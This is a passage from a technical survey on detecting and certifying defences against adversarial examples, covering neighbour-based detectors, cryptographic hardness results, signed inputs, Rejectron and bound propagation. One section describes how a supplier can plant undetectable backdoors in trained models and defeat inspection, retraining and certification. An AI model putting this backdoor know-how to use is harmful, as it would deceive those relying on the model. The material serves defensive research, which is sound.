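The estimate is 1.7 for neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 12.5 for neighbours at distances 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4. It is higher in the second case because the distances are closer together, as they are in a high-dimensional region, where almost all the volume of a ball lies near its surface and the nearest neighbours are therefore all at nearly the same distance. In the example with equal densities, the estimate is about 1.5 for the ordinary point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

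An attack can raise this value because it can change every pixel independently, whereas ordinary images vary in far fewer ways. The altered image also tends to have neighbours from more than one class, and together these neighbours span more dimensions than a single class does. Ma and colleagues compute the estimate at every layer and train a simple classifier on the results. The comparison takes little computation, since 20 or 30 neighbours from a random batch of 100 training images are enough.

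They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen adversarial input a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen input from the other group. Guessing gives 50%. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with both unaltered and randomly perturbed images in the other group.

| Attack | Kernel density | Local intrinsic dimensionality |
|---|---|---|
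| One-step gradient attack | 64.9% | 82.4% |
| Iterative attack, stopped once the label changes | 68.4% | 82.5% |
| Iterative attack, fixed number of steps | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Optimisation-based attack | 91.4% | 98.9% |

An AUC averages over the examples one attack program produced, so it does not measure worst-case performance. Ma and colleagues present their measure mainly as a way to characterise adversarial examples, not as a complete defence. Its classifier needs adversarial examples to train on. One trained only on the one-step attack still reached 82–93% on four other attacks, so the signal is not specific to one attack. But Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found the measure ineffective when the attacker crafted the examples on a different network. This is a serious weakness because an attacker who cannot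 see the defender's weights would naturally craft examples on a substitute network.

Researchers continue to develop this kind of detector. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, summarise each known class by the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of its representations. An input with representation z then has the score

min over classes of (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

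the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. This distance takes account of how widely each feature normally varies. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score in the first but only 0.25 in the second. The detector needs only a mean and a matrix for each class, not every stored example. Zhang, Hu and colleagues estimate both in a way that tolerates contaminated data, and they apply the same score to machine-written text and to false statements by language models.

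### Searching billions of images

A stored collection may also be too small to contain anything similar to an ordinary input. In *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) tested how much a larger collection helps, using up to 50 billion images from social media. Their system finds the 50 images most similar to the input and takes a weighted average of the labels the network has already computed for them. An altered image affects the answer only through the choice of neighbours. Approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of images.

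With no defence, the network labelled 76.1% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 3.8% after an attack that used the same network. The best version of the neighbour search, which used one billion images with hashtags related to the ImageNet classes, scored 68.1% on unaltered pictures and 46.2% on attacked ones. With only the 1.3 million ImageNet training images to search, it scored 47.1% and 28.6%. Searching 50 billion randomly chosen images did slightly worse than searching the billion selected ones, but the larger collection also used more compressed representations, so the two results are not directly comparable. When the collections were the same size, accuracy was one to four percentage points higher with selected images than with random ones.

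A much simpler defence, which combines predictions from several crops of the picture, scored 45.6% against the same attack, so the benefit of a huge database was modest in that test. The database had a clearer advantage against attacks crafted on a smaller network, scoring 58.7% compared with 51.2% for the crop-based defence. In both tests, the attacker did not know about the defence.

One could turn Dubey and colleagues' classifier into a detector that refuses any input on which the network and the neighbours disagree. Its false positive rate would be at least 8%, because the network classifies 8% more of the unaltered images correctly than the neighbours do. Accuracy also rose slowly with the size of the database, as each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points.

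### How close is the boundary?

An attacker who wants an inconspicuous change has little reason to alter the input further once the label has changed. On the number line with a decision boundary at 1.0, an attack on the input 0.85 might stop at 1.01. Most ordinary inputs lie further from the boundary, at least when the network classifies them accurately, so unusual closeness is a sign of tampering. A detector can estimate this distance in several ways.

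One way to check for a nearby boundary is to sample random points around the input and count how many the network labels differently. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, found that a small cube around an adversarial example overlaps substantially with the region of the true label. Their classifier therefore combines information from across the cube instead of relying on a single point. A detector could use the same samples and flag an input if too many of them have a different label.

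Random sampling only detects boundaries that are very close. Consider a classifier that adds up all the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 picture with weights of equal size, positive or negative. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε moves all 3,072 values in the harmful direction, and the effects add up. If the defender instead changes each value by a random amount between −ε and ε, most of the effects cancel. The standard deviation of the change in score is 1/√(3 × 3,072), or 1/96, of the largest change the attacker can make. If the altered picture is past the boundary by 1/96 of the attacker's maximum, about 16% of the random neighbours have the original label. If it is past the boundary by 3/96, only about one in 700 does. An attacker can evade this test by using a few per cent more of the budget than it takes to cross the boundary.

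An attack finds the boundary more efficiently than random noise because it moves in the right direction. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes several detectors that attack each input. One of them, Attack as Defense, counts the steps needed to change the label and compares that count with the counts for inputs known to be altered or unaltered. With steps of 0.02 on the number line, the input at 1.01 changes label after one step, while an ordinary input at 0.75 takes 13. Another detector, Attackdist, instead measures how much the attack changes the input.

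These detectors resemble Counter-Attack, but they set their thresholds from data rather than from the attacker's budget. The threshold can therefore be much smaller than ε, which reduces false positives but removes the guarantee, because an attacker with enough budget can move the input well past the boundary.

Feinman and colleagues switched off random units in a network (dropout) and measured how much its output varied over 50 runs. They expected more variation when the input was close to a boundary. When an iterative attack on CIFAR-10 stopped as soon as the label changed, the output varied more for the adversarial image than for the original in 83% of cases. When the attack continued for a fixed number of steps, this was true in only 4% of cases, and the average change to the image grew from 0.48 to 2.14 in the ℓ2 norm.

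Density fell for 99% of those same images, compared with 76% of images from the attack that stopped early. The two signals can therefore compensate for each other. A detector that combined them had an overall AUC of 93% on MNIST, 86% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on SVHN. To evade it, an attacker would need an image that is far enough past the boundary and close to ordinary examples of the wrong class.

Attacking an input again can also recover its original label, which is more useful than a refusal when a car is reading road signs. When a detector flags an input, Morimoto and colleagues' method alters the input until the network's label changes, then returns the new label. This resembles the search in Tramèr's construction of a classifier from a detector, but it is fast and has no guarantee. Morimoto and colleagues say the method has difficulty when an attack leaves the input far from the boundary,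 or when the attacker has chosen a wrong label that the network originally considered unlikely.

In a boundary-density detector, "boundary density" means how near, or how many, decision boundaries are around a single input. It can also mean how many ordinary inputs lie close to a boundary. This second kind of density determines the detector's false positive rate, as it does for an exact check, so a network is easier to protect when its boundaries run through regions with few ordinary inputs. Tanay and Griffin's 2016 theory, which Feinman and colleagues cite, concerns this second kind. It holds that adversarial examples occur where a boundary runs close to the manifold of training data.

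### When neighbour rules are provably robust

Comparing an input with stored examples can give a guarantee if the data are favourable. Take the simplest rule, which returns the label of the nearest stored example. Suppose that any two ordinary inputs with different labels, including the stored examples, are at least 2r apart, and that every ordinary input is within distance δ of a stored example with the same label.

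An attacker moves an ordinary input x by at most ε, to x̂. By the triangle inequality, x̂ is at most ε + δ from a stored example with the right label, and at least 2r − ε from every stored example with a wrong one. The rule therefore gives the right label whenever ε + δ < 2r − ε, or

ε < r − δ/2.

With very dense sampling, the rule still classifies an input correctly after a change of almost half the distance between classes. No classifier can do better for every pair of inputs, because a point halfway between two classes could have come from either.

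A detector can go further by refusing any input that is more than δ from every stored example. It still accepts all ordinary inputs. To get a wrong answer accepted, an attacker would have to bring x within δ of an example with another label, and that example is at least 2r from x. The detector is therefore safe for

ε < 2r − δ.

The detector's limit is exactly twice the classifier's, the same factor as in Tramèr's theorems. But here both the classifier and the detector are efficient, since each only compares the input with every stored example once. If classes on a number line are 2 apart and every ordinary input has a suitable stored example within 0.1, the classifier resists changes below 0.95 and the detector resists changes below 1.9.

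Real data may not meet these conditions. If classes overlap, r is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. A single stored example with a wrong label also causes wrong answers for inputs near it. Papernot and McDaniel found mislabelled images in the test sets of both MNIST and SVHN. Taking a vote among several neighbours reduces the effect of such errors. Dubey and colleagues, citing an analysis by Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, say that the robustness of neighbour rules depends critically on the number of neighbours. They did not try the modified rule that Wang and colleagues had proposed, because it does not scale to collections as large as theirs.

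Dense sampling is the harder condition to meet. Suppose the inputs of one class fill a cube in d dimensions with sides of length 1, and we measure distance in the ℓ∞ norm. Each stored example covers a smaller cube with sides of length 2δ, so the class needs at least (1/(2δ))ᵈ examples. For δ = 0.1, this is 5ᵈ, which is 25 examples in two dimensions and about 9.8 million in ten. Fifty billion examples, the size of Dubey's largest collection, could cover the cube in 15 dimensions but not in 16. Halving δ multiplies the number required by 2ᵈ.

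The relevant d is the number of ways ordinary inputs vary, which is usually much smaller than the number of pixels. Widely separated classes also allow a larger δ, so they need fewer examples. But the number of examples needed still grows exponentially with d, and high dimension also makes comparisons with neighbours easier to disrupt. Ma and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Amsaleg and colleagues that the change needed to alter the expected order of an input's neighbours shrinks towards zero as the local dimension and the number of samples grow.

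### Certifying a neighbour rule

Even without these conditions, a defender can efficiently certify the nearest-neighbour rule at a particular input. Let D₁ be the distance from the input to its nearest stored example, and D₂ the distance to the nearest one with a different label. Moving the input by ε changes each distance by at most ε, so the label cannot change within a radius of

(D₂ − D₁)/2.

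If D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 3, the rule is locally robust up to a radius of 1. A similar bound holds when the five nearest neighbours vote between two labels. The winning label stays the same as long as its third-nearest example is closer than the other label's third-nearest example, so half the difference between those two distances is a certified radius.

For a single neighbour and ordinary straight-line distance, a computer can also find the exact decision boundary distance in polynomial time. A point z is at least as close to a stored example b as to another example c when

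2(c − b)·z ≤ ‖c‖² − ‖b‖².

For each example b with a different label from x, the computer finds the point z nearest to x that is at least as close to b as to every example with x's label. The squared terms in z cancel when squared distances are compared, so each condition is linear and the problem is a convex quadratic program, which standard methods solve efficiently. The smallest of these distances is the exact answer. With N stored examples, there are fewer than N programs, each with fewer than N conditions. For ReLU networks, the same question is NP-hard.

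This guarantee applies to distances between raw inputs, which are a poor measure of how similar two images look. For example, a handwritten 1 can be closer to a 7 than to a shifted copy of itself. If the 1 is a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, on a black background, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels completely, an ℓ2 distance of √40, or about 6.3. Adding a horizontal bar of six pixels at the top turns it into a 7, at a distance of only √6, or about 2.4.

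Detectors for images therefore usually compare hidden representations, which respond less to such shifts. But the certified radius then applies to changes in the representation, not to the pixel changes that the attacker's budget limits. If the representation is L-Lipschitz, the radius in pixel space is (D₂ − D₁)/(2L), so the loose bounds on L for standard networks shrink the certified radius here too. Computing exactly how far the representation can move is again a network verification problem.

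Dubey and colleagues found a related trade-off when they varied the layer used for their search. Searches using early layers lost less accuracy as attacks grew stronger, presumably because the attacks changed those layers' representations less. Searches using later layers were usually more accurate overall, because differences that do not affect an image's meaning have less influence on those layers' representations.

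## The case that the answer depends on computing power

NP-completeness could not rule out efficient detection, because it concerns only the worst case. Encryption and digital signatures are built on problems that cryptographers believe are hard on almost every randomly generated instance. Researchers have used the same tools to construct learning tasks. In some, an attacker with modest resources can cause wrong answers that no efficient defender can notice. In others, a fast check catches every attack that an efficient attacker could find, although an attacker with unlimited time would get past it.

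### An attack that no efficient defender can notice

In public-key encryption, anyone with the public key, pk, can encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the secret key, sk. Encryption uses fresh randomness each time, so encrypting the same bit twice gives two different ciphertexts. The scheme is secure if no polynomial-time algorithm that knows only pk can guess an encrypted bit noticeably better than chance.

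Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, turn any such scheme into a classification task with the labels 0 and 1. An ordinary input has three parts,

(pk, y, Enc(pk, y)),

where y is a random bit and Enc(pk, y) is its encryption. The true label is the bit inside the ciphertext. On ordinary inputs the open bit beside the ciphertext is the same, so a classifier that copies the open bit is always right and needs no training.

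The attacker draws two independent random bits, y and y′, and sends

(pk, y′, Enc(pk, y)).

This amounts to replacing an ordinary input's open label with a random bit. The true label is still y, but the open label no longer gives any information about it. A defender who could answer correctly noticeably more than half the time could also guess encrypted bits noticeably better than chance, which the security of the scheme rules out. The attacker randomises the open label instead of always flipping it, because a defender could counter constant flipping by answering the opposite of the open label.

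The defender cannot notice the replacement either. Let p(a, b) be the probability that a defender flags an input with open bit a and hidden bit b. The defender flags ordinary inputs at the rate [p(0,0) + p(1,1)]/2 and the attacker's inputs at the average of all four probabilities. The second rate minus the first is

[p(0,1) − p(0,0)]/4 + [p(1,0) − p(1,1)]/4.

Each bracket compares two inputs that differ only in the encrypted bit. If the difference in either bracket were noticeable, the defender's flags would reveal something about encrypted bits, so both differences must be negligible.

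Gluch and colleagues let the attacker send any input, but this attack changes at most one bit of an ordinary input, so it also fits a perturbation budget of one bit. At that budget, no efficient detector can have a robust accuracy with detection noticeably above 50%. The detector succeeds on an ordinary input only if it outputs the input's open label and, when the attacker flips that label, does not output the flipped one. For a given ciphertext, the detector can succeed when the open label is 0 or when it is 1, but not in both cases, and it cannot tell which label is genuine.

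Someone with the secret key would score 100% by decrypting, and a defender with unlimited time could find the key by trying every possible key. The defender's difficulty is therefore purely computational. A single polynomial-time attack defeats every polynomial-time defender, even those that run much longer than the attack. A 2025 construction by Gluch and co-authors needed fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data and probably requires stronger assumptions.

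### Robust classifiers that nobody can find

Decryption is an efficient robust classifier for this task, but constructing it requires the secret key. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) had already shown that a robust classifier can exist even when nobody can find it efficiently. The paper first proves that, for a broad set of tasks, a learner with enough time can find a robust classifier from relatively few examples whenever one exists. It then constructs a task that an efficient learner can solve with a simple linear classifier when the inputs are unaltered. A classifier that withstands large alterations also exists for this task, but no efficient algorithm in the statistical query model can learn to resist even small ones. In that model, a learner can ask for approximate averages over the data but never sees individual examples.

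The restriction to statistical queries left open whether an algorithm that examines individual examples could succeed. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaced that restriction with a standard cryptographic assumption. The robust classifier for its task also tolerates larger alterations, about as large as the examples themselves. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar and colleagues, 2019) proved more such separations, along with "win-win" results in which a failure of efficient robust learning would provide a tool for building cryptography.

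In these tasks, training a robust classifier takes too long, but anyone who was given one could run it quickly. Tramèr noted that such tasks may still have efficient detectors. The encryption task is worse for the defender because it also rules out efficient detection.

### Models supplied by someone else

A customer who receives a trained model might hope to certify its robustness before using it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest supplier can prevent this. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model with a hidden flaw, then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that changes a few bits of an application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the bank approves the loan.

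Their first construction works for any model. A digital signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures, and without the secret key nobody can efficiently sign a new message. The supplier treats one part of each input as a message and another as a possible signature, and adds a check to the original classifier. If the signature is valid, the check determines the output; otherwise, the classifier's output is unchanged. The supplier can activate this backdoor on any input by writing a valid signature into it. Without the secret key, no efficient test can find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. Someone who reads the model's code might still notice the signature check.

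Even that inspection would not detect the second construction. It applies to random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer of cosines. The weights into the hidden layer are random, and only the output layer is trained. The supplier runs the method honestly on the customer's data but draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution, which has a periodic pattern along one secret direction. Adding a secret vector to any input flips the sign of every cosine and so reverses the answer. Distinguishing these weights from honestly drawn ones would be as hard as solving certain lattice problems on which post-quantum cryptography relies. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

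Undetectable backdoors limit what an efficient program can certify. Suppose a program efficiently certifies local robustness and never issues a false certificate. Every input to a backdoored network has an adversarial example nearby, so the program can't certify any input at a radius large enough to include the backdoor's changes. If it could certify a noticeable share of inputs on an honestly trained network at that radius, a customer could expose the backdoor by comparing the two rates. But no efficient test can expose the backdoor, so the program must also fail to certify almost every input on the honest network, however robust that network is.

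The conclusion depends on how the supplier trained the network. The proofs of full undetectability cover two training methods that keep their random hidden layer fixed, and Goldwasser and colleagues call these results a proof of concept. They leave open whether undetectable backdoors can also be planted in deep networks trained in the usual way. If a network's architecture guarantees a small Lipschitz constant, as SortNet's does, efficient certificates succeed on many inputs. By the same argument, nobody can hide a backdoor that relies on input changes within the certified size in such a network from a customer who inspects it.

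Other remedies have gaps. A supplier could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, but the customer would also have to verify the random numbers used, because the backdoor enters through them. The customer could retrain the model a little to try to disrupt the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged.

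Checking when the model answers works better, if the backdoor changes the input only slightly. Randomized smoothing runs the model on copies of the input with added noise. The noise destroys the signature that triggers the backdoor, so nearly all the copies get the ordinary answer. This requires only a constant number of runs and no knowledge of where the backdoor is. But the noise must be larger than the supplier's change to the input, and more noise makes the model less accurate. A supplier who knows the noise level and can make larger changes can use an error-correcting code to preserve the signature.

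### Signed inputs

Signatures can also protect a classifier. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) start from any classifier h that is vulnerable to small alterations and attach a signature σ to each ordinary input x. The new classifier returns h(x) if the signature is valid and otherwise refuses to answer. An attacker who changes x needs a new signature, which takes the secret key or an infeasible amount of computation.

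In this simple version, the classifier needs the public key, which no ordinary training set would contain. Garg and colleagues therefore create a new pair of keys for every example and include the public key in the input. An attacker could then replace that key with their own and sign the altered input. To prevent this, they encode the public key with an error-correcting code. The attacker would have to change a constant fraction of the encoded bits to make them decode to a different key, which is more than the perturbation budget allows.

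Suppose h is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs and on 60% after an attacker changes up to b bits. Against any polynomial-time attacker, the signed version is wrong on at most 5%, plus a negligible amount, even if the attacker can change a constant fraction of the code's n bits. An attacker with unlimited time can forge a signature by exhaustive search and raise the error to at least 60% by changing b + ℓ bits, where ℓ is the length of a signature. Signatures can be so short that ℓ grows more slowly than any power of n, so the two kinds of attacker need to change very different numbers of bits.

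The check is fast, refuses no ordinary input, and needs no decision boundary distances or comparisons with stored data. But it lets the classifier refuse to answer, which may be unacceptable in a car that has to respond to a road sign. For cases where an answer is required, Garg and colleagues construct a separate task with two labels, in which each input contains many copies of a signature so that the attacker cannot destroy them all. The classifier always answers, and is almost always right against efficient attackers but no better than chance against ones with unlimited computing power. This second method works only for the constructed task and cannot be added to an existing one.

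Garg and colleagues also prove that a defence of this type must rely on hard problems. If ordinary inputs are easy to generate and a classifier resists efficient attackers noticeably better than unlimited ones, then one can efficiently generate logical formulas that almost always have a satisfying assignment, although no efficient algorithm can find it. Even if such formulas exist, limiting the attacker's computing power does not help the defender in some tasks. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed in 2019 that polynomial-time attackers can find adversarial examples with comparatively few changes when the components of an input are independent and the attacker's budget limits how many of them may change.

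A signature shows where data came from and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are accurate. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), makes the same distinction about programs that fetch information from the web. A cryptographic check can confirm that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that the report is correct. If a camera signed its pictures, a classifier could reject any picture that somebody edited afterwards, including the altered panda. But the camera would also sign a picture of a road sign with an adversarial sticker on it.

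### Refusing what the training data do not settle

Signatures protect only inputs that a trusted source has signed, and defences built around the usual perturbation budgets protect only against small changes. Real attackers do not keep to either limit. For example, spammers sometimes cover part of an explicit picture with a large coloured rectangle to get it past a filter. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove a guarantee for arbitrary inputs that holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows everything about the trained classifier. The guarantee requires the defender to see a whole batch of unlabelled inputs before answering.

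The batch is necessary because an attacker who finds a single wrongly classified input can send it again and again. Each copy may look ordinary, while a thousand copies together are suspicious. The method, Rejectron, assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to a known class of classifiers, and works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that fits all the training examples.
2. Look for another classifier c in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share τ of the batch, counting only inputs not yet refused.
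3. If there is one, refuse every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop and label the remaining inputs with h.

In the earlier number-line example, the true boundary is at 1.0. Suppose the training examples lie below 0.9 or above 1.2, and h puts the boundary at 1.05. An attacker fills 30% of the batch with copies of 1.02, which h labels A although the right answer is B. A classifier with its boundary at 0.95 fits the training examples just as well but disagrees with h on all those copies. If τ is 5%, Rejectron refuses every input between 0.95 and 1.05. If only one input in a thousand were at 1.02, Rejectron might accept it with the wrong label, because it limits the share of errors rather than judging each input separately.

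When the algorithm stops, h is wrong on at most a fraction τ of the batch. If h were wrong on more, the true labelling rule would meet the conditions in step 2, and the algorithm would have continued. Rejectron also never refuses a training example, so with enough training examples it seldom refuses unaltered inputs from the same source.

Let v be the VC dimension of the class. With n training examples and a batch of n inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that both the share of wrong answers in the batch and the share of unaltered inputs refused are at most

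τ = √((2v/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. For v = 10 and δ = 1%, the limit is about 6% for n = 100,000 and 2% for n = 1,000,000. There is no fixed limit on refusals of altered inputs, since a defender should refuse a batch that consists entirely of unfamiliar material.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do much better for some classes. Their lower bound on the expected sum of the two rates is proportional to √(v/n), so halving the rates takes about four times as many examples, compared with twice as many in ordinary learning. The test batch has to be large too. If even the best classifier in the class is wrong on a share η of the examples, the guaranteed rates cannot fall below the order of √η. The bounds are a poor fit for large neural networks, since with a VC dimension of one million and a million examples, the formula gives a limit above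 100%.

Rejectron runs for at most 1/τ rounds. Each round makes one call to a procedure that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on a given dataset. The dataset contains the training examples, heavily weighted and with their usual labels, and the remaining batch, with the opposite of h's labels. Rejectron is efficient if this procedure is, but for many classes of classifier the procedure is not efficient. Even for linear classifiers, minimising errors exactly is NP-hard when none of them fits the data perfectly. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple variant on handwritten letters, using a classifier trained on lower-case letters. The variant kept accuracy high, and most of the inputs it refused were capital letters or misclassified inputs that a simulated spammer sent repeatedly.

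### Either an attack or a defence

The encryption task favours the attacker, and the signature task favours the defender. Gluch and colleagues prove that every learnable classification task has a winner of one kind or the other, provided the winning side has about quadratically more computing power. They measure computing power by the size of a circuit, meaning its number of logic gates. For each size S, and each task that circuits of size roughly √S can learn, at least one of these exists:

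- a transferable attack of size proportional to S, which fools every defender much smaller than √S; or
- a defence of size proportional to S, which withstands every attacker much smaller than √S.

If constants and logarithms are ignored, a side with a trillion gates can win against opponents with fewer than a million.

In a transferable attack, every defender within the computing limit gets many of the attacker's inputs wrong, and none flags those inputs at a noticeably different rate from ordinary ones. In a defence, the defender publishes a classifier f and a rule for flagging inputs, but keeps the rule's random choices private. Against every attacker within the limit, either f must answer mostly correctly or the rule must flag the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from ordinary ones.

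It is not obvious that a defence or a transferable attack must always exist. If there is no transferable attack, every attacker has a defender that can resist it, but different attackers might require different defenders, and a defence must resist all of them at once. The proof closes this gap with game theory. It uses a table with a row for every small attacker and a column for every small defender. Each entry is the probability that the defender answers the attacker's input correctly, plus a measure of how well the defender's flags distinguish the attack. The defender tries to maximise this number and the attacker tries to minimise it.

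John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that such a game has a definite value if both sides can choose their strategies at random. Lipton and Young showed in 1994 that each side can do nearly as well by choosing at random from a short list of strategies. Here the list contains little more than √S circuits, each of size about √S, so one circuit of size about S can hold them all, which explains the quadratic gap.

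If the value of the game is low, the attacker's short list is a transferable attack, because no small defender can answer well against it or tell the inputs apart. If the value is high, the defender has a list that does well against every small attacker. To turn this list into a defence, the defender publishes an ordinary trained classifier f and flips a private coin. If the coin lands heads, the defender flags any input that the list flags, and if it lands tails, any input where the list's answer differs from f's.

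Suppose a small attacker fools f. If the list's flags distinguish the attacker's inputs from ordinary inputs, so does the rule, though only half as well because of the coin. If they do not, the list's answers must be mostly correct, so they differ from f's wrong ones and the rule flags the attacker's inputs more often than ordinary inputs. The argument still holds when the attacker studies f before choosing an input, because a small circuit can train f, and so the attacker and the training procedure together still count as a small attacker in the game.

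The proof needs every input to have exactly one right label, so that when f and the list disagree, one of them must be wrong. When a model writes text, two different answers can both be good, so a disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong. Gluch and colleagues construct a task of this kind that has neither an attack nor a defence when the gap is slightly less than quadratic. They leave open whether a smaller gap would be enough for classification.

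The guarantees are much weaker than the word "defence" suggests. For a task that small circuits can learn with 1% error, one version of the theorem gives either of the following:

| If an attack exists | If a defence exists |
|---|---|
| Every small defender is wrong on at least 10% of the attacker's inputs | Against each small attacker, f is wrong on less than 25% of inputs, or |
| Flag rates differ by less than 1 percentage point | flag rates differ by at least 0.005 percentage points |

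If a rule flags 1% of ordinary inputs and its rate on the attacker's inputs differs by 0.005 percentage points, a defender would need millions of the attacker's inputs to notice the difference. The rule may flag any share of ordinary inputs, and it may even flag attacks less often than ordinary inputs. A flagged input with a wrong answer still counts as an error. Such a rule therefore gives little help to a defender who has to decide whether to act on one particular answer.

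Some defences are far better than the theorem requires. Gluch and colleagues describe one for numbers between 0 and 2ⁿ − 1, where the label is 1 for every number at or above an unknown threshold and 0 for the rest. The defender flags any input between the largest training example labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. Every misclassified input must lie in that gap, so the defender flags all of them, whatever the attacker's computing power. With 1,000 evenly distributed random examples, the gap contains about 0.2% of ordinary inputs on average. The same idea fails when the label is 1 only inside an unknown interval. If no training example lies inside the interval, a short interval could lie between any two examples, and the defender would have to flag almost everything.

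Gluch and colleagues call the dichotomy good news either way, since defenders can use a defence if it exists and can otherwise stop looking for one within their computing power. But the proof does not show which side wins for a given task. It also gives no practical way to find the winning circuits, because the table has a row or column for every circuit up to the size limit.

### Are the constructed tasks too artificial?

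Photographs do not arrive with their labels encrypted beside them, so one may doubt that the encryption task tells us anything about image recognition. Gluch and colleagues reply by extending any task with two labels into one that has a transferable attack. Each ordinary input x becomes

(pk, x, Enc(pk, 0)),

and the rule for the true label is to take the label of x and flip it if the ciphertext contains a 1. Ordinary ciphertexts always contain 0, so no ordinary label changes and the task is exactly as learnable as before. The attacker encrypts a random bit instead. Half the time this reverses the true label, and no efficient defender can notice.

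The extension shows that a transferable attack can exist however easy or natural the original task is, but not that the original task itself has one. All the difficulty is in the added ciphertext, and the attack succeeds only because the labelling rule makes the correct label depend on that ciphertext. In ordinary image classification, people would not label a picture of a panda differently because its file contained encrypted data. The construction is closer to tasks in which the answer depends on hidden content. For example, a mail filter that sees an encrypted attachment and a description of its supposed contents is in much the same position as the defender in the encryption task.

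People easily recognise ordinary photographs that have been slightly altered, so the label is not hidden in the way an encrypted bit is. The tasks described by Bubeck and colleagues are a closer analogy, because a good classifier exists for them too but is hard to find. No one has proved that image recognition is such a task.

Garg and colleagues anticipate the same objection to their signed inputs. They answer that nobody had previously proved that computational hardness could help a defender. They add that the number of ways to alter an input grows exponentially with its length, so efficient attackers could be much weaker than unlimited ones on natural tasks. They also note that some trained networks seem to resist known attacks, while certificates have to cover attackers with unlimited time. Certificates that cover only efficient attackers might therefore prove more robustness.

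So far, there is little sign that computational hardness protects image classifiers. If it did, fast attacks would miss many adversarial examples that an exhaustive search can find. On the small networks that Marro and Lombardi tested, the adversarial examples found by fast attacks were on average only a few per cent farther from the original input than the nearest one.

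## Whether worst-case hardness binds on networks in use

Worst-case hardness rarely prevents attacks on trained networks, so it might not prevent verification either. But verification is harder than attack because it requires ruling out every counterexample. We cannot tell from NP-completeness how much computation verification needs on networks that people actually train, or whether designers can choose networks that need less.

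### Bounding a whole neighbourhood

To certify that a network keeps the label y throughout a neighbourhood, a verifier shows that, for every other label j, the difference g between the score for y and the score for j stays above zero. It does this by computing a lower bound on g over the whole neighbourhood. If the bound is positive for every j, the label cannot change. If the bound is zero or negative for any j, the network may still be robust, because the bound may be lower than the true minimum of g.

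The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which records a lowest and a highest value for every unit, layer by layer. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it multiplies positive weights by the lowest inputs and negative weights by the highest. This takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. Its weakness is that it treats the units as independent, even when they depend on the same input.

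Consider

g(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x between 0 and 1.

The two terms cancel, so g is always 0.5. Interval bounds use only the range of each ReLU, which is 0 to 1, so they allow the first to be 0 while the second is 1. The resulting lower bound on g is −0.5, and the proof fails.

Cutting the range into pieces tightens the bound. On a piece of length w, the two terms can differ by at most w, so the lower bound on g is 0.5 − w. With two equal pieces the bound is exactly 0, which is not enough, but with three it is about 0.17, which proves that g is positive.

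This method soon becomes unusable as the number of inputs grows. If g has one such pair of terms for each of d inputs, the bound on a box is 0.5 minus the sum of its side lengths. To keep this bound positive, each side must be cut into 2d + 1 equal pieces, giving (2d + 1)ᵈ boxes. For d = 10 this is about 1.7 × 10¹³ boxes, which would take more than six months to check at a million per second. Using boxes of other shapes barely reduces the number. If a box's sides add up to less than 0.5, its volume is less than (1/(2d))ᵈ, so any division needs more than 10¹³ boxes.

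The CROWN method solves this example because it bounds each unit by linear functions of the network's inputs instead of by two numbers. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) equals x, so the bound is 0.5 + x − x = 0.5. The same calculation works for any d.

A ReLU is harder to bound when its input x can be negative or positive. If x ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, CROWN uses

λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

where the slope λ may be any number from 0 to 1. Suppose x in the example can now lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The upper line is (x + 1)/2, so

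g(x) ≥ 0.5 + λx − (x + 1)/2 = (λ − ½)x.

The minimum is −0.5 with λ = 0 or λ = 1, no better than with intervals, and 0 with λ = ½. A refinement called α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent, but no choice of slope is enough to prove that g is positive.

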